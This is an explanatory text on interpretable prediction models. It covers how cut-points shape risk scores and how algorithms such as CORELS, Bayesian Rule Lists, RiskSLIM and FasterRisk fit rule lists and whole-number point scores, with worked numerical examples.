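CHADS2 shows how an age cutoff can make estimated risk change suddenly. A 74-year-old whose only other risk factor is hypertension has one point and an estimated yearly stroke risk of 2.8%. When she turns 75, she gets a second point and her estimated risk rises to 4.0%. Aging does not otherwise change her score in the 20 years before or after that birthday.

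A made-up example shows how large the errors can be. Suppose the true risk rises steadily from 2% at age 55 to 10% at 95, and patients are spread evenly across those ages. A model with one cut at 75 assigns each patient their group's average risk, which is 4% for the younger group and 8% for the older. The true risk is 5.8% at 74 and 6.2% at 76, a difference of 0.4 percentage points, but the model's estimates differ by 4 points. The model also gives a 76-year-old and a 94-year-old the same risk, although their true risks are 6.2% and 9.8%.

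The usual remedy is more cuts. With cuts at 65, 75 and 85, the estimates in this example become 3%, 5%, 7% and 9%. The largest error falls from two percentage points to one, and each jump between estimates falls from four percentage points to two. Zhu and colleagues' score for intensive care gives 0 points up to age 45, then 4, 7, 11 and 13 points above age 80. More cuts can also fit a curved relationship. The same score gives no points for a lowest glucose reading between 63 and 106 and more points for readings on either side, which a single cut could not do.

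The jumps get smaller but don't disappear. In Zhu and colleagues' score, passing 74 adds four points. For a patient with 56 points, that raises the estimated risk of death from 23.5% to 29.8%.

More cuts also make the model larger. Fifteen variables need 15 point values with one cut each, and 60 with four cuts each. Zhu and colleagues therefore limit both the number of variables and the total number of cuts. Extra cuts add less work for a nurse, who still adds up one number per variable, than for someone checking whether all 60 values make sense. Each cut adds more complexity to a rule list than to a risk score, because a rule list has no points to add up and may need another rule for every band.

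### Signs of poor cut-points

If a cut-point reflects a real pattern, it should reappear when the algorithm runs on slightly different data. Angelino and colleagues' ten-fold cross-validation produced ten lists, all of which predicted arrest for people aged 21 to 22 with two or three prior offences. Only three also did so for people aged 23 to 25, so three lists would predict arrest for a 24-year-old with two prior offences and seven would predict no arrest. In the list at the front of the paper, the age band ends at 23, but none of the bands in the appendix ends there.

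A cut-point that looks wrong to a doctor may or may not be a mistake. If a score gave 7 points for ages 60 to 74, 5 for 75 to 80 and 9 above that, the dip would probably be due to chance in a small group. Merging the bands or requiring points to rise with age would remove it. For prothrombin time, a measure of how slowly blood clots, Zhao and Welsch's method flagged values of 11.5 seconds or more, a threshold inside the reference range of 9.4 to 12.5. Two-thirds of the flagged patients had the most advanced liver disease. Laboratories use different normal ranges for this test, so someone would need to check how these patients' samples were measured before accepting or rejecting the cut-point.

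A third check is to train an additive model, which can fit a detailed curve for each variable, and compare its accuracy on new data with that of the model built on cut-points. If adding cut-points closes the gap, the original ones were too few or in the wrong places. Zhao and Welsch allow at most two cuts per numerical variable, and on six data sets their AUC was 0.003 to 0.017 lower than that of the explainable boosting machine, an additive model. On the bank marketing data, where the gap was 0.006, letting their method choose from a finer grid of cut-points recovered only 0.001. Better placement alone was evidently not enough. The limit of two cuts may be the cause, but they did not test a higher limit.

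## Fitting a rule list

Once the conditions are ready, an algorithm must choose which ones to use and in what order. The oldest methods build a list quickly, one rule at a time, without checking whether a better list exists. Newer methods search far more widely, and some can prove that they have found the best list.

### Greedy methods

A greedy algorithm makes whichever choice looks best at each step and never revises it. CART, from 1984, and C4.5, from 1993, build decision trees this way. Rudin and Ertekin, in *Learning Customized and Optimized Lists of Rules with Mathematical Programming*, illustrate the procedure with a hospital that wants to predict whether its emergency room will reach capacity. The algorithm tries every available question, such as whether the room was full yesterday, and picks the one that produces the two groups with the most uniform outcomes. It then splits each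 group in the same way until every group has a single outcome. A tree this detailed would overfit, so a final stage prunes branches that classify too few cases correctly. Greedy algorithms for rule lists similarly choose one rule, set aside the cases it decides, and choose the next rule for the rest.

A made-up example shows how a greedy algorithm can miss the best list. Of 100 patients, 20 meet condition A, another 20 meet condition B, and only these 40 fall ill. Condition C is true of 15 patients from each group and of five healthy patients. As the only rule in a list, A or B makes 20 mistakes and C makes 15, so a greedy algorithm starts with C. Adding A and then B leaves five mistakes, because the first rule has already classified the five healthy patients as ill. The list "A, then B" is one rule shorter and makes no mistakes. CART would also start with C. Its tree could still classify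 everyone correctly, but it would have to test A and B on both branches, giving it six leaves when three are enough.

RIPPER, a greedy rule-learning program from 1995, partly deals with this. It grows each rule one condition at a time and then trims it. After finishing the list, it checks whether changing a rule would help, which might well repair this example. But it revises one rule at a time, so it can still miss improvements that require changing two rules at once.

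Greedy methods remain popular because they are fast and often accurate enough. Angelino and colleagues compared CART, C4.5, RIPPER and several other methods on the Broward data and found no statistically significant differences in test accuracy. On a second data set, C4.5 produced large trees at every setting they tried. Rudin and Ertekin's main complaint is that when a greedy tree predicts badly, nobody can tell whether every small tree would do badly or whether the algorithm missed a good one. That matters to a hospital or court deciding whether it needs a black box.

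### Bayesian rule lists

Letham, Rudin and colleagues introduced Bayesian Rule Lists in 2015, in a paper on predicting strokes. Their method gives every possible list a prior probability, which is higher for lists with few rules and few conditions per rule. It multiplies this prior by the likelihood, the probability of the observed outcomes if the list were right. The lists with the highest products best balance brevity and fit.

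The prior on list length is a Poisson distribution whose mean the analyst sets. With a mean of three, a list is 277 times as likely to have three rules as ten. Any particular ten-rule list is even less likely, because the probability of length ten is split among many more possible lists.

The method samples lists because there are far too many to score them all. Starting from one list, it repeatedly proposes a small random change, such as adding a rule, removing one or moving one to another position. It usually accepts a change that makes the list more probable and sometimes accepts one that makes it less probable, which helps it escape lists that are better only than their neighbours. If it runs for long enough, it visits the most probable lists most often.

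Each rule gives a probability instead of a yes or no. The method pulls this probability towards 50% when the rule covers few cases. For example, if a rule covers three patients who all had strokes, the estimated probability of a stroke is 80%, not 100%.

A sampler cannot show how close its best list is to the best possible one, and agreement between repeated runs is weak evidence that it is close. Pellegrina and Vandin (2024), in *Scalable Rule Lists Learning with Sampling*, ran a faster version of the method ten times on American census data to predict who earned over $50,000. All ten runs returned the same list. Its error, including a small penalty for length, was 0.238, while the best possible list scored 0.176. Predicting a low income for everyone would score about 0.24. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Bayesian method maximises a probability rather than minimising this score.

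### CORELS

CORELS, the program of Angelino and colleagues, finds the best list and proves that it is the best. It scores a list by

R = error + λK,

where "error" is the share of training cases that the list gets wrong, K is the number of rules without the default, and λ is the penalty for each rule. With λ = 0.01, a rule has to reduce the error by more than one percentage point to be worth adding. The best list is the one with the lowest R.

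The program uses branch and bound, a way to search a large space while discarding whole regions of it. It keeps a queue of partial lists, which at first contains only the empty list, and repeats four steps:

1. Take a partial list from the queue and calculate b, the lowest R that it or any extension of it could have.
2. If b is at least as high as the best R so far, discard the partial list and every extension.
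3. Otherwise, add a default rule and calculate R. If this is lower than the best so far, record it as the new best.
4. Put every extension by one more rule into the queue.

When the queue is empty, the program has either scored or ruled out every possible list. That completed search is the certificate of optimality.

The method depends on having a b that is easy to calculate. CORELS uses

b = mistakes already made by the rules so far + λK,

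with the mistakes counted as a share of all cases. It leaves out the default rule's mistakes, because later rules might correct them. The proof that b works takes two lines. New rules go at the end of a list, so the earlier rules still decide the same cases and make the same mistakes. The new rules can only add mistakes of their own and increase K, so no extension can have an R below b.

Suppose the training data cover 1,000 people, 450 of whom were rearrested, and λ is 0.01. The empty list predicts no arrest for everyone and makes 450 mistakes, so R is 0.45. The program tries a first rule that captures 300 people, meaning it determines their predictions. Of these, 200 were rearrested, so the rule predicts arrest and makes 100 mistakes. The default makes another 250 mistakes among the remaining 700 people. A second rule captures 80 more people, 50 of whom were rearrested.

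| Partial list | Mistakes by its rules | Mistakes by the default | R | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 450 | 0.45 | 0 |
| First rule | 100 | 250 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| First and second rules | 130 | 200 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Rival first rule | 340 | not needed | not needed | 0.35 |

The rival captures 700 people and gets 340 of them wrong, so its b is 0.34 + 0.01 = 0.35. No list that starts with it can beat the 0.35 the program already has, so the program discards them all. With 122 conditions, roughly the number in the Broward data, this single calculation removes about 206 million lists of up to five rules.

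### Further ways to shorten the search

With the one-step lookahead, the program stops extending a partial list once b + λ reaches the best R so far, because any extension raises b by at least λ. If the rival had made 335 mistakes, its b would have been 0.345, just below the best R of 0.35, so the program would have had to score it. But every longer list starting with it would have an R of at least 0.355, so the program would not have needed to extend it.

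Rule mining already drops conditions that hold for less than a share λ of the cases. The minimum-support bound applies the same limit within a list. Each rule must capture at least that share of all cases, or 10 people in the example, not counting those that earlier rules captured. A stricter version counts only the cases that the rule classifies correctly. A rule that captures 15 people and classifies eight of them correctly fails this test, since removing it would add at most 0.008 to the error and reduce the penalty by 0.01.

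The best list also has a maximum length. The empty list gets at most half the cases wrong, so the best R cannot exceed 0.5. R includes the length penalty λK, so K cannot exceed 1/(2λ), which is 50 rules when λ is 0.01. The limit tightens as the search finds better lists. Once the best R so far is 0.35, a list that begins with the two rules in the example, whose b is 0.15, can improve on it only with at most 19 more rules.

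CORELS also shrinks the search by discarding reorderings of the same conditions. Two partial lists with the same conditions in different orders leave the same people for later rules, so any later rules work equally well after either. The two lists can differ only in their own mistakes on people who meet more than one condition. CORELS therefore keeps a map from each set of conditions to the best order found so far and discards the other orders. Five conditions have 120 possible orders. For 100 conditions and lists of up to five rules, the map reduces the maximum number of partial lists to examine from 9.1 billion to 390 million.

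Finally, CORELS accounts for people with identical records but different outcomes. If 40 people meet exactly the same conditions and 15 of them were rearrested, every list makes at least 15 mistakes among them. The program adds these unavoidable mistakes to b for everyone the partial list has not yet captured.

No single technique makes the problem manageable. Angelino and colleagues measured what each one contributes by switching it off. On the Broward data, the search took about 13 times as long without the lookahead and eight times as long without the map. Without the bound for identical records, it ran out of memory after two hours, at about 250 gigabytes, and was still far from finished. On data about police searches in New York, the map mattered most, and removing it made the algorithm at least 68 times slower.

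### Running times

The Broward search covered 6,217 people and 122 conditions, with λ at 0.005. It took about a minute on a server. The program usually found the best list within a second or two and spent the rest of the time proving that no other list was better. On a laptop, the whole search took 36 seconds and examined 28 million partial lists. Checking every list of up to five rules would have taken nine hours, and checking every list of up to ten rules would have taken about 21 million years. Angelino and colleagues estimate that even CORELS would have needed 13.5 days on the computers of 1984, which helps explain why the designers of CART settled for a greedy method.

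The New York data contain 29,595 police stops in which officers frisked or searched someone, and the task is to predict whether they found a weapon. With 46 conditions, the time depended heavily on λ:

| λ | Rules in the best list | Time to find it | Total time, including the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2 | 0.002 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.008 seconds | 70 seconds |
| 0.0025 | 6 to 10 | 56 seconds | 27 minutes |

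A smaller penalty makes longer lists worth considering, and the number of possible lists grows very quickly with length. Extra people are much less of a problem than extra conditions. Angelino and colleagues also fitted lists to a training set of 566,839 stops, but with only 20 or 28 conditions. They warn that the program may be unable to complete the proof when many relevant conditions overlap heavily, because it then has little basis for discarding any of them.

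A user who runs out of time still has the best list found so far and a limit on how much better any other list could be. If the best R so far is 0.35 and the lowest b in the queue is 0.33, the search may not have found the best list yet, but that list's R can be at most 0.02 lower.

Rudin and Ertekin had earlier written the same kind of problem as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, and given it to a general-purpose solver. This is slower than CORELS but easier to adapt. For example, a user can add a line that limits false alarms to 20%, whereas adding a constraint to CORELS may require working out new bounds and rewriting the program. The speed difference may matter less than it did. Vidal and Ferry (2026) report in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that better algorithms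 and hardware have made such solvers between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s.

### What the certificate leaves open

The certificate covers only R on the training data, so it does not directly guarantee accuracy on new cases. On the Broward data, average training accuracy was never more than about one percentage point above average test accuracy. But the ten Broward lists from cross-validation still gave different predictions for a 24-year-old with two prior offences, even though each was provably the best for its own training data.

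A list is also best only for a given λ. In the worked example, raising λ to 0.03 would give the one-rule list an R of 0.38 and the two-rule list an R of 0.39, so the shorter list would be better. No theorem determines which penalty is right for a court. Lower penalties also made the lists vary more from one training set to another.

The proof also doesn't cover the choice of conditions. When Angelino and colleagues gave the program only age and prior offences, it returned a two-rule list with a certificate as valid as the one for the longer list. A reader therefore can't tell from the certificate whether someone forgot to supply a useful condition.

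R also shares accuracy's weakness when an outcome is rare. Officers found weapons in only about 5% of the New York stops, so Angelino and colleagues repeated weapon cases in the training data until they were much more common. The certificate then applies to the altered data, and someone must also choose how often to repeat the rare cases.

A certificate also does not show that a condition causes the outcome. One of the New York lists predicts a weapon if the stop took place on the transit system. That could reflect how the police chose whom to stop there, so the rule is poor evidence that being on the transit system makes people carry weapons.

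### Falling rule lists and falling trees

A doctor with a full waiting room may care more about finding the sickest patients first than about overall accuracy. Wang and Rudin introduced falling rule lists for such cases in 2015. The estimated risk in a falling rule list never rises from one rule to the next, so the patients at highest risk match one of the first few rules, and the doctor can stop reading there.

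The two-rule list in the CORELS example happens to be falling, with rearrest rates of 67% for the first rule, 63% for the second and 32% for everyone else. If a third rule captured 40 of the remaining people and 30 of them had been rearrested, its rate of 75% would break the pattern. Moving that rule to the top might not help, because it would then also capture people the first two rules had captured, and its rate could change.

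The constraint rules out one of the New York lists, which predicts a weapon if the officer saw a suspicious object, no weapon if the stop was outdoors, and a weapon in all other cases. The middle rule sets aside a low-risk group so that the default applies to a riskier one. A falling list can't use this order, so it may need more rules or make more mistakes.

The constraint also makes the search harder. Angelino and colleagues note that even the minimum-support bound of CORELS no longer holds, because removing a rule changes the rates of the rules below it and can break the falling order. *An Optimization Approach to Learning Falling Rule Lists* (Chen and Rudin, 2017) therefore presents an algorithm that builds many lists by picking at random among the rules its bounds still allow, then returns the best one found after a fixed number of attempts. Like Wang and Rudin's sampler, it cannot guarantee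 the best falling list.

Exact search also works for trees, and the best-known program for it is GOSDT (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020). Much like CORELS, it minimises the error plus a penalty for each leaf of the tree. The best way to finish a tree for a group of people depends only on who is in the group, so GOSDT solves each group once and reuses the answer wherever the group reappears. CORELS uses the same fact to discard reorderings. A tree can be more compact than a list if different groups need different follow-up questions, but there are many more trees to search.

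*Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas. In a falling tree, the risks of the endings decline along any path from the top. The program adds a penalty each time both answers to a question lead to further questions. A tree with no such questions is a rule list, so a high penalty produces something close to a list. With a low penalty, the result is an ordinary tree with declining risks. The user also sets a maximum depth and a minimum number of cases for each ending.

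The falling constraint gives the program a simple way to discard candidates. Suppose a path has just passed an ending with a risk of 60%, and the next question would create a group with an average risk of 70%. However the program divides that group, at least one part will have a risk of 70% or more, which violates the constraint, so the program can discard the question. Using arguments like this, the program finds all the near-best trees within the user's limits, while the earlier methods return one list at a time. It also builds combinations of conditions as it runs, so nobody has to generate them beforehand.

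Babbar, Rudin and colleagues report that falling trees predict at least as well as falling lists and usually reach high-risk cases after fewer questions. But unlike a falling list, a falling tree with branches doesn't give the reader a ranking of all its groups from top to bottom. Risks decline along each path but not across the whole tree, so an ending deep in one branch can carry a higher risk than an ending near the top of another.

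### Larger data sets

Exact search becomes slow with millions of records because the program has to count mistakes across all of them for every partial list. Pellegrina and Vandin's method, SamRuLe, avoids this by running CORELS on a random sample. It returns the resulting rule list with a guarantee about the full data.

The guarantee has two settings, ε and θ. With 95% probability, the score of the returned list exceeds the best possible score by at most ε times that best score, or ε times θ if the best score is below θ. The required sample size depends on these settings, the maximum size of the list and, weakly, the number of conditions, but not on the number of records in the full data. For the census data, with 175 conditions, up to four rules of one condition each, ε = 0.5 and θ = 0.025, the formula requires about 32,500 records. Doubling the number of conditions would raise this by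 less than a tenth, but it would make the search on the sample much harder.

The guarantee is quite loose at these settings. The best score on the census data is 0.176, so the guarantee allows scores up to 0.264, which is worse than predicting a low income for everyone. In ten runs, however, SamRuLe found either the best list or one of two slight variants, which scored 0.1763 and 0.1775. Guaranteeing scores this close to the best requires a lower ε, and the sample size grows roughly with 1/ε².

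Pellegrina and Vandin report that SamRuLe was up to a hundred times faster than CORELS, but six of their eight data sets were small ones enlarged by copying every record 100 or 200 times. The original census data contain 32,561 people, about as many as the sample in the calculation above, so sampling them at those settings would gain little. The better evidence comes from two physics data sets with 5 million and 11 million genuine records, on which SamRuLe finished in under 18 minutes. Even there, SamRuLe does not prove that no list is better, but gives a limit on the loss that probably holds.

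With sampling, someone still has to choose the cut-points in advance. *Neural Rule Lists* (Xu, Walter and Vreeken, 2025) presents NeuRules, a method that learns the cut-points, the combinations of conditions and the order of the rules together. It uses gradient descent, the technique that trains neural networks, which repeatedly makes small changes to all the numbers in a model to reduce its error.

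Moving a rule's cut-point from 75 to 75.1 usually changes no predictions, which gives gradient descent no direction in which to adjust it. One solution is to train a softened version first. For example, "age 75 or over" could become the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−(age − 75)/T)), where T controls the softness. With T at 5 years, the condition is 45% true at age 74 and 73% true at 80, and a small shift in the cut-point changes both figures slightly. As T shrinks towards zero, the values approach 0% and 100%, and the condition becomes a yes-or-no test. Xu and colleagues also soften the order of the rules and gradually harden it during training, so that the final model is a strict rule list.

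They report better predictions than both exact-search and neural competitors across a wide range of data sets. Like a greedy algorithm, however, gradient descent can settle on a list that no small change improves even though a better one exists, and it supplies no lower bound to reveal this. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention*, add that gradient-based rule learners in general make hard yes-or-no choices when predicting but treat those choices as smooth when calculating which way to adjust. Because this is an approximation, some of the adjustments can point the wrong way. The two researchers are promoting a rival method, which itself grows its rules greedily.

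## Fitting a risk score

To fit a risk score, an algorithm has to choose a few conditions and give each a small whole number of points. Ordinary logistic regression quickly finds the best coefficients if they can take any value, but rounding them to the nearest whole numbers often doesn't give the best whole-number points.

### Rounding a logistic regression

Many developers work in two steps. They fit a logistic regression with few variables, then turn its coefficients into points. Ustun and Rudin tested three common ways of doing the second step:

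- Plain rounding replaces each coefficient with the nearest whole number.
- Rescaled rounding first multiplies all the coefficients by the same number, so that the largest becomes 5 or −5, and then rounds them.
- Unit weighting gives every factor one point, plus or minus, as in Burgess's parole table.

Suppose a regression gives three risk factors the coefficients 0.4, 0.45 and 1.2. Rounding to the nearest integer turns these into 0, 0 and 1. The first two factors disappear from the score, although together they should add 0.85, more than two-thirds of the third coefficient.

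Multiplying the coefficients and the constant by 2.5 before rounding avoids most of the rounding error. The coefficients become 1, 1.125 and 3, which round to 1, 1 and 3, and the constant becomes −5. Whoever prepares the risk table then divides each total by 2.5 before converting it into a probability. In effect the coefficients are 0.4, 0.4 and 1.2, almost the same as the originals.

| Patient's risk factors | Risk from the regression | Plain rounding | With the multiplier |
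|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9% | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| First and second | 24.0% | 11.9% | 23.1% |
| Third only | 31.0% | 26.9% | 31.0% |
| All three | 51.2% | 26.9% | 50.0% |

A nurse using the score never has to divide anything, because the table lists the risk for each total.

Rescaled rounding also uses a multiplier, but the version that Ustun and Rudin tested doesn't divide by it afterwards. In the example, the points become 2, 2 and 5 and the constant becomes −8. The patient with the first two factors then has a total of −4, which gives a predicted risk of 1.8% instead of 24%. The ranking of patients barely changes, so the AUC hardly falls, which may be why people overlook the error in predicted risk. Developers can avoid this error by estimating the risk at each total from data, as Gage and colleagues did for CHADS2.

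### The objective of RiskSLIM

Ustun and Rudin instead search among whole-number points from the start. According to Vidal and Ferry, their earlier program, SLIM, minimizes the share of cases the score gets wrong, plus a penalty for each item with non-zero points and a tiny penalty on the size of the points. This last penalty makes SLIM choose 1, 1 and 2 over 2, 2 and 4 when both lead to the same decisions. SLIM suits a single yes-or-no decision at a fixed cut-off, but its totals do not translate into probabilities.

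RiskSLIM, its successor, is for risk scores. It minimises

average of log(1 + e^(−y·s)) + C × (number of items with non-zero points),

where s is a person's total including the constant, y is 1 if the outcome happened and −1 if it did not, and C is the penalty for each item. The first part is the logistic loss. For each person, it equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the score gave to what actually happened. If the score predicted an 80% risk, the loss is 0.22 for a patient who fell ill and 1.61 for one who did not. A prediction of 99% that turns out wrong costs 4.61.

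This loss rewards good calibration because, among patients with the same total, predicting the observed frequency of illness always gives the lowest average loss. If 30 of 100 such patients fall ill, predicting 30% for all of them gives an average loss of 0.611, compared with 0.765 for predicting 10% and 0.795 for predicting 60%.

The user decides which points the program may use, typically whole numbers from −5 to 5. The user can also set C, but it is easier to fix the maximum number of items and make C so small that it only breaks ties. Even for a five-item score, with 36 conditions to choose from, there are about 38 billion ways to pick the items and give each a nonzero whole number of points from −5 to 5, before choosing the constant.

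Users can also add their own requirements, such as allowing at most three age cut-points, forbidding the use of both "male" and "female", or requiring a predicted risk of at least 90% for men with hypertension. Rounding a regression's coefficients can't guarantee such requirements, because a model that meets them before rounding may violate them afterward.

### Cutting planes and the optimality gap

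Calculating the logistic loss of one candidate score means going through every record. RiskSLIM avoids most of this work by using the fact that the loss is a bowl-shaped function of the points. A straight line that touches a bowl-shaped curve at one place lies below it everywhere else, so the loss and its slope at one candidate give a lower limit on the loss of every other candidate. With several items the line becomes a plane, hence the name "cutting plane".

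For example, suppose a score has one item and no constant, 75% of the people with the item fall ill, and the program must assign the item from −5 to 5 points. Only the loss among these people depends on the points assigned, because everyone else's total is always zero. The program calculates the loss at 0 and at 3 points and draws the two lines.

| Points | Lower limit from the two lines | Actual loss |
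|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.443 | 0.563 |
| 2 | 0.596 | not needed |
| 3 | 0.799 | 0.799 |
| Any other value | 0.943 or more | not needed |

The lowest limit is at 1 point, so the program calculates the loss there and gets 0.563. Every other value has a limit above 0.563, so 1 point is provably the best choice. The program needed only three calculations to choose among eleven candidates.

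The optimality gap measures how close the program is to proving that its best solution is optimal. It is the difference between the best loss so far and the lowest loss the program has not yet ruled out, as a share of the best loss so far (strictly, both include the penalty for items). After the first two calculations, the best loss is 0.693 and the lowest loss not ruled out is 0.443, so the gap is 36%. After the third, the gap is zero, which certifies that the best solution found is optimal.

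Earlier cutting-plane algorithms have to find the best whole-number solution to the approximate problem after adding each plane, which gets harder as the planes accumulate. In a test with 50,000 artificial cases and 20 variables, such an algorithm stalled on its 86th round and still had a poor risk score after six hours.

Ustun and Rudin's lattice cutting-plane algorithm avoids this by combining the planes with branch and bound, the method that CORELS uses for rule lists. It works on one region of possible scores at a time:

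1. Find the point values in the region with the lowest approximate loss, allowing fractions. This is a quick calculation.
2. If even that loss is no better than the best score so far, discard the region.
3. If the values are all whole numbers, calculate the true loss, add a new plane and update the best score if this one beats it.
4. If some value is a fraction, such as 2.4 points for diabetes, split the region into scores with at most 2 points for diabetes and scores with at least 3.

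On the same artificial data, this algorithm found a score within 10% of the optimum after nine minutes and the best one after almost four hours. As with CORELS, extra records slow the search much less than extra conditions do. Calculating planes from the data took under 1% of the running time on all six real data sets that Ustun and Rudin used. Strongly correlated conditions slow the search more, because they produce many almost equally good scores that are hard to rule out.

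### Results on six data sets

Ustun and Rudin compared RiskSLIM with the three rounding methods on scores with at most five items. The scores predicted high income, breast cancer, poisonous mushrooms, rearrest after prison, spam and responses to a bank's telephone marketing. They gave RiskSLIM 20 minutes per score and used five-fold cross-validation. Each cell shows the calibration error (the average gap between predicted and observed risk), then the AUC.

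| Data | Plain rounding | Rescaled rounding | Unit weighting | RiskSLIM | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10.5%, 0.787 | 19.5%, 0.813 | 25.4%, 0.814 | 2.6%, 0.854 | 9.7% |
| Breast cancer | 10.5%, 0.832 | 16.2%, 0.846 | 8.5%, 0.842 | 5.0%, 0.843 | 0% |
| Mushrooms | 22.1%, 0.890 | 8.0%, 0.951 | 19.9%, 0.969 | 1.8%, 0.989 | 0% |
| Rearrest | 7.3%, 0.555 | 24.2%, 0.692 | 21.8%, 0.698 | 2.4%, 0.699 | 3.9% |
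| Spam | 15.0%, 0.620 | 29.5%, 0.875 | 33.4%, 0.861 | 11.7%, 0.928 | 27.8% |
| Marketing | 2.6%, 0.574 | 11.2%, 0.700 | 6.2%, 0.715 | 1.3%, 0.760 | 3.5% |

RiskSLIM has the lowest calibration error in every row, but part of that advantage would disappear if the developer of a rounded score estimated the risk at each total from data. Doing so would not change the AUC, because the score would still rank people the same way. RiskSLIM's AUC is clearly higher on four of the data sets. For breast cancer and rearrest, however, one point per factor ranked people practically as well as optimised points, much as Vold found with parole scores in 1931.

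Plain rounding turned every coefficient in the final marketing score into zero, leaving only the constant. The score therefore gave everyone a risk of 11.9%, close to the true average of 11.3%. As a result, its calibration error on the training data was only 0.6%, lower than any other method's, but its AUC was 0.5.

RiskSLIM proved that its score was the best possible on only two of the six data sets. Its spam score had a loss of 0.349 and an optimality gap of 27.8%, so the best possible loss could be anywhere from 0.252 to 0.349, and the score may already be the best one. The income score was not the best, because Ustun and Rudin used a more careful kind of rounding to find a score of the same size with a loss of 0.383, compared with RiskSLIM's 0.385.

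That method rounds the coefficients of 1,100 regressions with different penalties, then changes each result's points one item at a time for as long as the loss falls. It matched RiskSLIM's AUC on the income and marketing data and came within 0.003 of it on the mushroom and breast cancer data. On the other two data sets, its AUC was 0.015 and 0.023 lower. So someone who cannot run an exact search can still get most of the benefit by trying many regressions and checking the loss after rounding.

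Exact search has a clearer advantage when the score must meet several requirements at once. When predicting seizures in intensive care under restrictions set by doctors, the best rounding method reached an AUC of about 0.75 and RiskSLIM reached 0.80. Someone who tried only rounding might have blamed the restrictions for the lower AUC.

### FasterRisk

RiskSLIM converts totals into probabilities without a multiplier, so each point always multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. More computing time cannot remove this limitation. With yes-or-no items, the only risks it can predict between 10% and 90% are 11.9%, 26.9%, 50%, 73.1% and 88.1%. In CHADS2, a point multiplies the odds by only about 1.5, so RiskSLIM could not have produced the CHADS2 table from any data.

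Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, presented a method that searches over multipliers as well as points. It gives up the certificate in return for speed. This is one of its scores, for predicting whether an American earned over $50,000 in 1994:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Married | 4 |
| Any capital gains | 3 |
| Aged 22 to 29 | −2 |
| High-school diploma only | −2 |
| No high-school diploma | −4 |

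| Total | −2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a high income | 4.4% | 13.6% | 35.0% | 50.5% | 65.0% | 92.2% |

A married 25-year-old with only a high-school diploma and no capital gains has a total of 0 points, which corresponds to a 13.6% chance. Each point multiplies the odds by about 1.8, so the score can predict a 35% chance, which RiskSLIM cannot do.

FasterRisk works in three steps. The first finds a good regression with few variables, without yet requiring whole-number coefficients. The usual way to get a small regression is to penalise large coefficients until most reach zero, but this also shrinks the ones that remain. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a penalised regression has coefficients 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. The shrinkage has already made it less accurate, and rounding the coefficients to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 makes it even less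 so.

FasterRisk instead limits the number of variables directly and chooses them by beam search. It tries each variable on its own and keeps the ten best one-variable models. It then tries adding every other variable to each of those, refits the most promising combinations and keeps the ten best two-variable models. It repeats this step until the models reach the size limit. Like a greedy algorithm, beam search can miss the best model, but only if none of the ten models kept at some stage leads to it.

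The second step creates a pool of alternatives. The program removes one variable from the best model, tries up to 50 replacements and refits the model each time. It keeps every version whose loss is at most 30% above the best model's, then does the same for each of the other variables. Two of its breast-cancer scores differ in one item. One subtracts two points for an oval shape, and the other adds one point for being 45 or over. Their AUCs on the same test data were 0.853 and 0.859, so a doctor could choose the one that makes more sense.

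In the third step, which Liu and colleagues call a star ray search, the program converts the coefficients of each model in the pool to whole numbers. It tries 20 multipliers, evenly spaced from 1 up to the value that makes the largest coefficient 5. For the coefficients 0.4, 0.45 and 1.2, the multipliers would run from 1 to 4.17. The program multiplies the coefficients by each one, rounds the results and keeps the version with the lowest loss. The search gets its name because multiplying a model's coefficients by larger numbers moves them outwards from zero in a straight line, so the models in the pool form rays like those of a star.

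The program also rounds one coefficient at a time, taking into account what it has already rounded. Suppose the factors worth 0.4 and 0.45 always occur in the same patients. Plain rounding gives those patients 0 points when they should have 0.85. Sequential rounding can round one coefficient down to 0 and then the other up to 1, which reduces the error from 0.85 to 0.15.

Liu and colleagues prove a limit on the loss that rounding adds, summed over all n cases:

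added loss ≤ √( n · Σᵢ Σⱼ (lᵢ xᵢⱼ)² uⱼ(1 − uⱼ) ).

Here xᵢⱼ is 1 if person i meets condition j and 0 otherwise, and uⱼ is the fractional part of the coefficient, such as 0.45. The number lᵢ, between 0 and 1, limits how steeply person i's loss can change. The product uⱼ(1 − uⱼ) is zero for a whole number and largest for a coefficient halfway between two whole numbers, which is why a well-chosen multiplier helps. The formula compares the score only with the regression it came from, so it doesn't measure how far either is from the best possible score.

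In Liu and colleagues' tests on six data sets, FasterRisk had the highest AUC on every one and finished within minutes. They stopped RiskSLIM after 15 minutes, a limit it reached on five of the data sets. On one of those, it reached the limit for every score with more than one item. FasterRisk's lead was largest on reoffending and credit data, where many variables are highly correlated. Liu and colleagues attribute the lead to the multipliers. But RiskSLIM did not finish most of its searches on those two data sets, which must explain part of the lead, although giving it an hour did not close the gap. Rudin helped develop both methods, so the comparison is not between rival groups.

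### Limiting variables and fixing directions

FasterRisk limits only the number of items, so it treats 40 laboratory tests with one cut-point each the same as ten tests with four.

GroupFasterRisk, the program behind Zhu and colleagues' intensive-care scores, adds a separate limit on the number of variables. It groups all the conditions from one measurement and counts the groups with any non-zero points. The user sets both limits, for example at most 15 variables and 50 items. Once a score uses age, a second cut-point for age counts towards the limit on items but not the limit on variables. The program otherwise follows the three steps of FasterRisk.

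It also lets users fix the direction of a variable's effect, called a monotonicity constraint. For example, a doctor may know that higher bilirubin, a sign of liver trouble, should never lower the predicted risk of death. If the conditions have the form "at or above this value", the constraint forbids negative points. In Zhu and colleagues' score, the 4, 7, 11 and 13 points for successive age bands come from adding 4 points at the first cut-point, 3 at the second, 4 at the third and 2 at the fourth. The total can fall with age only if one of those additions is negative.

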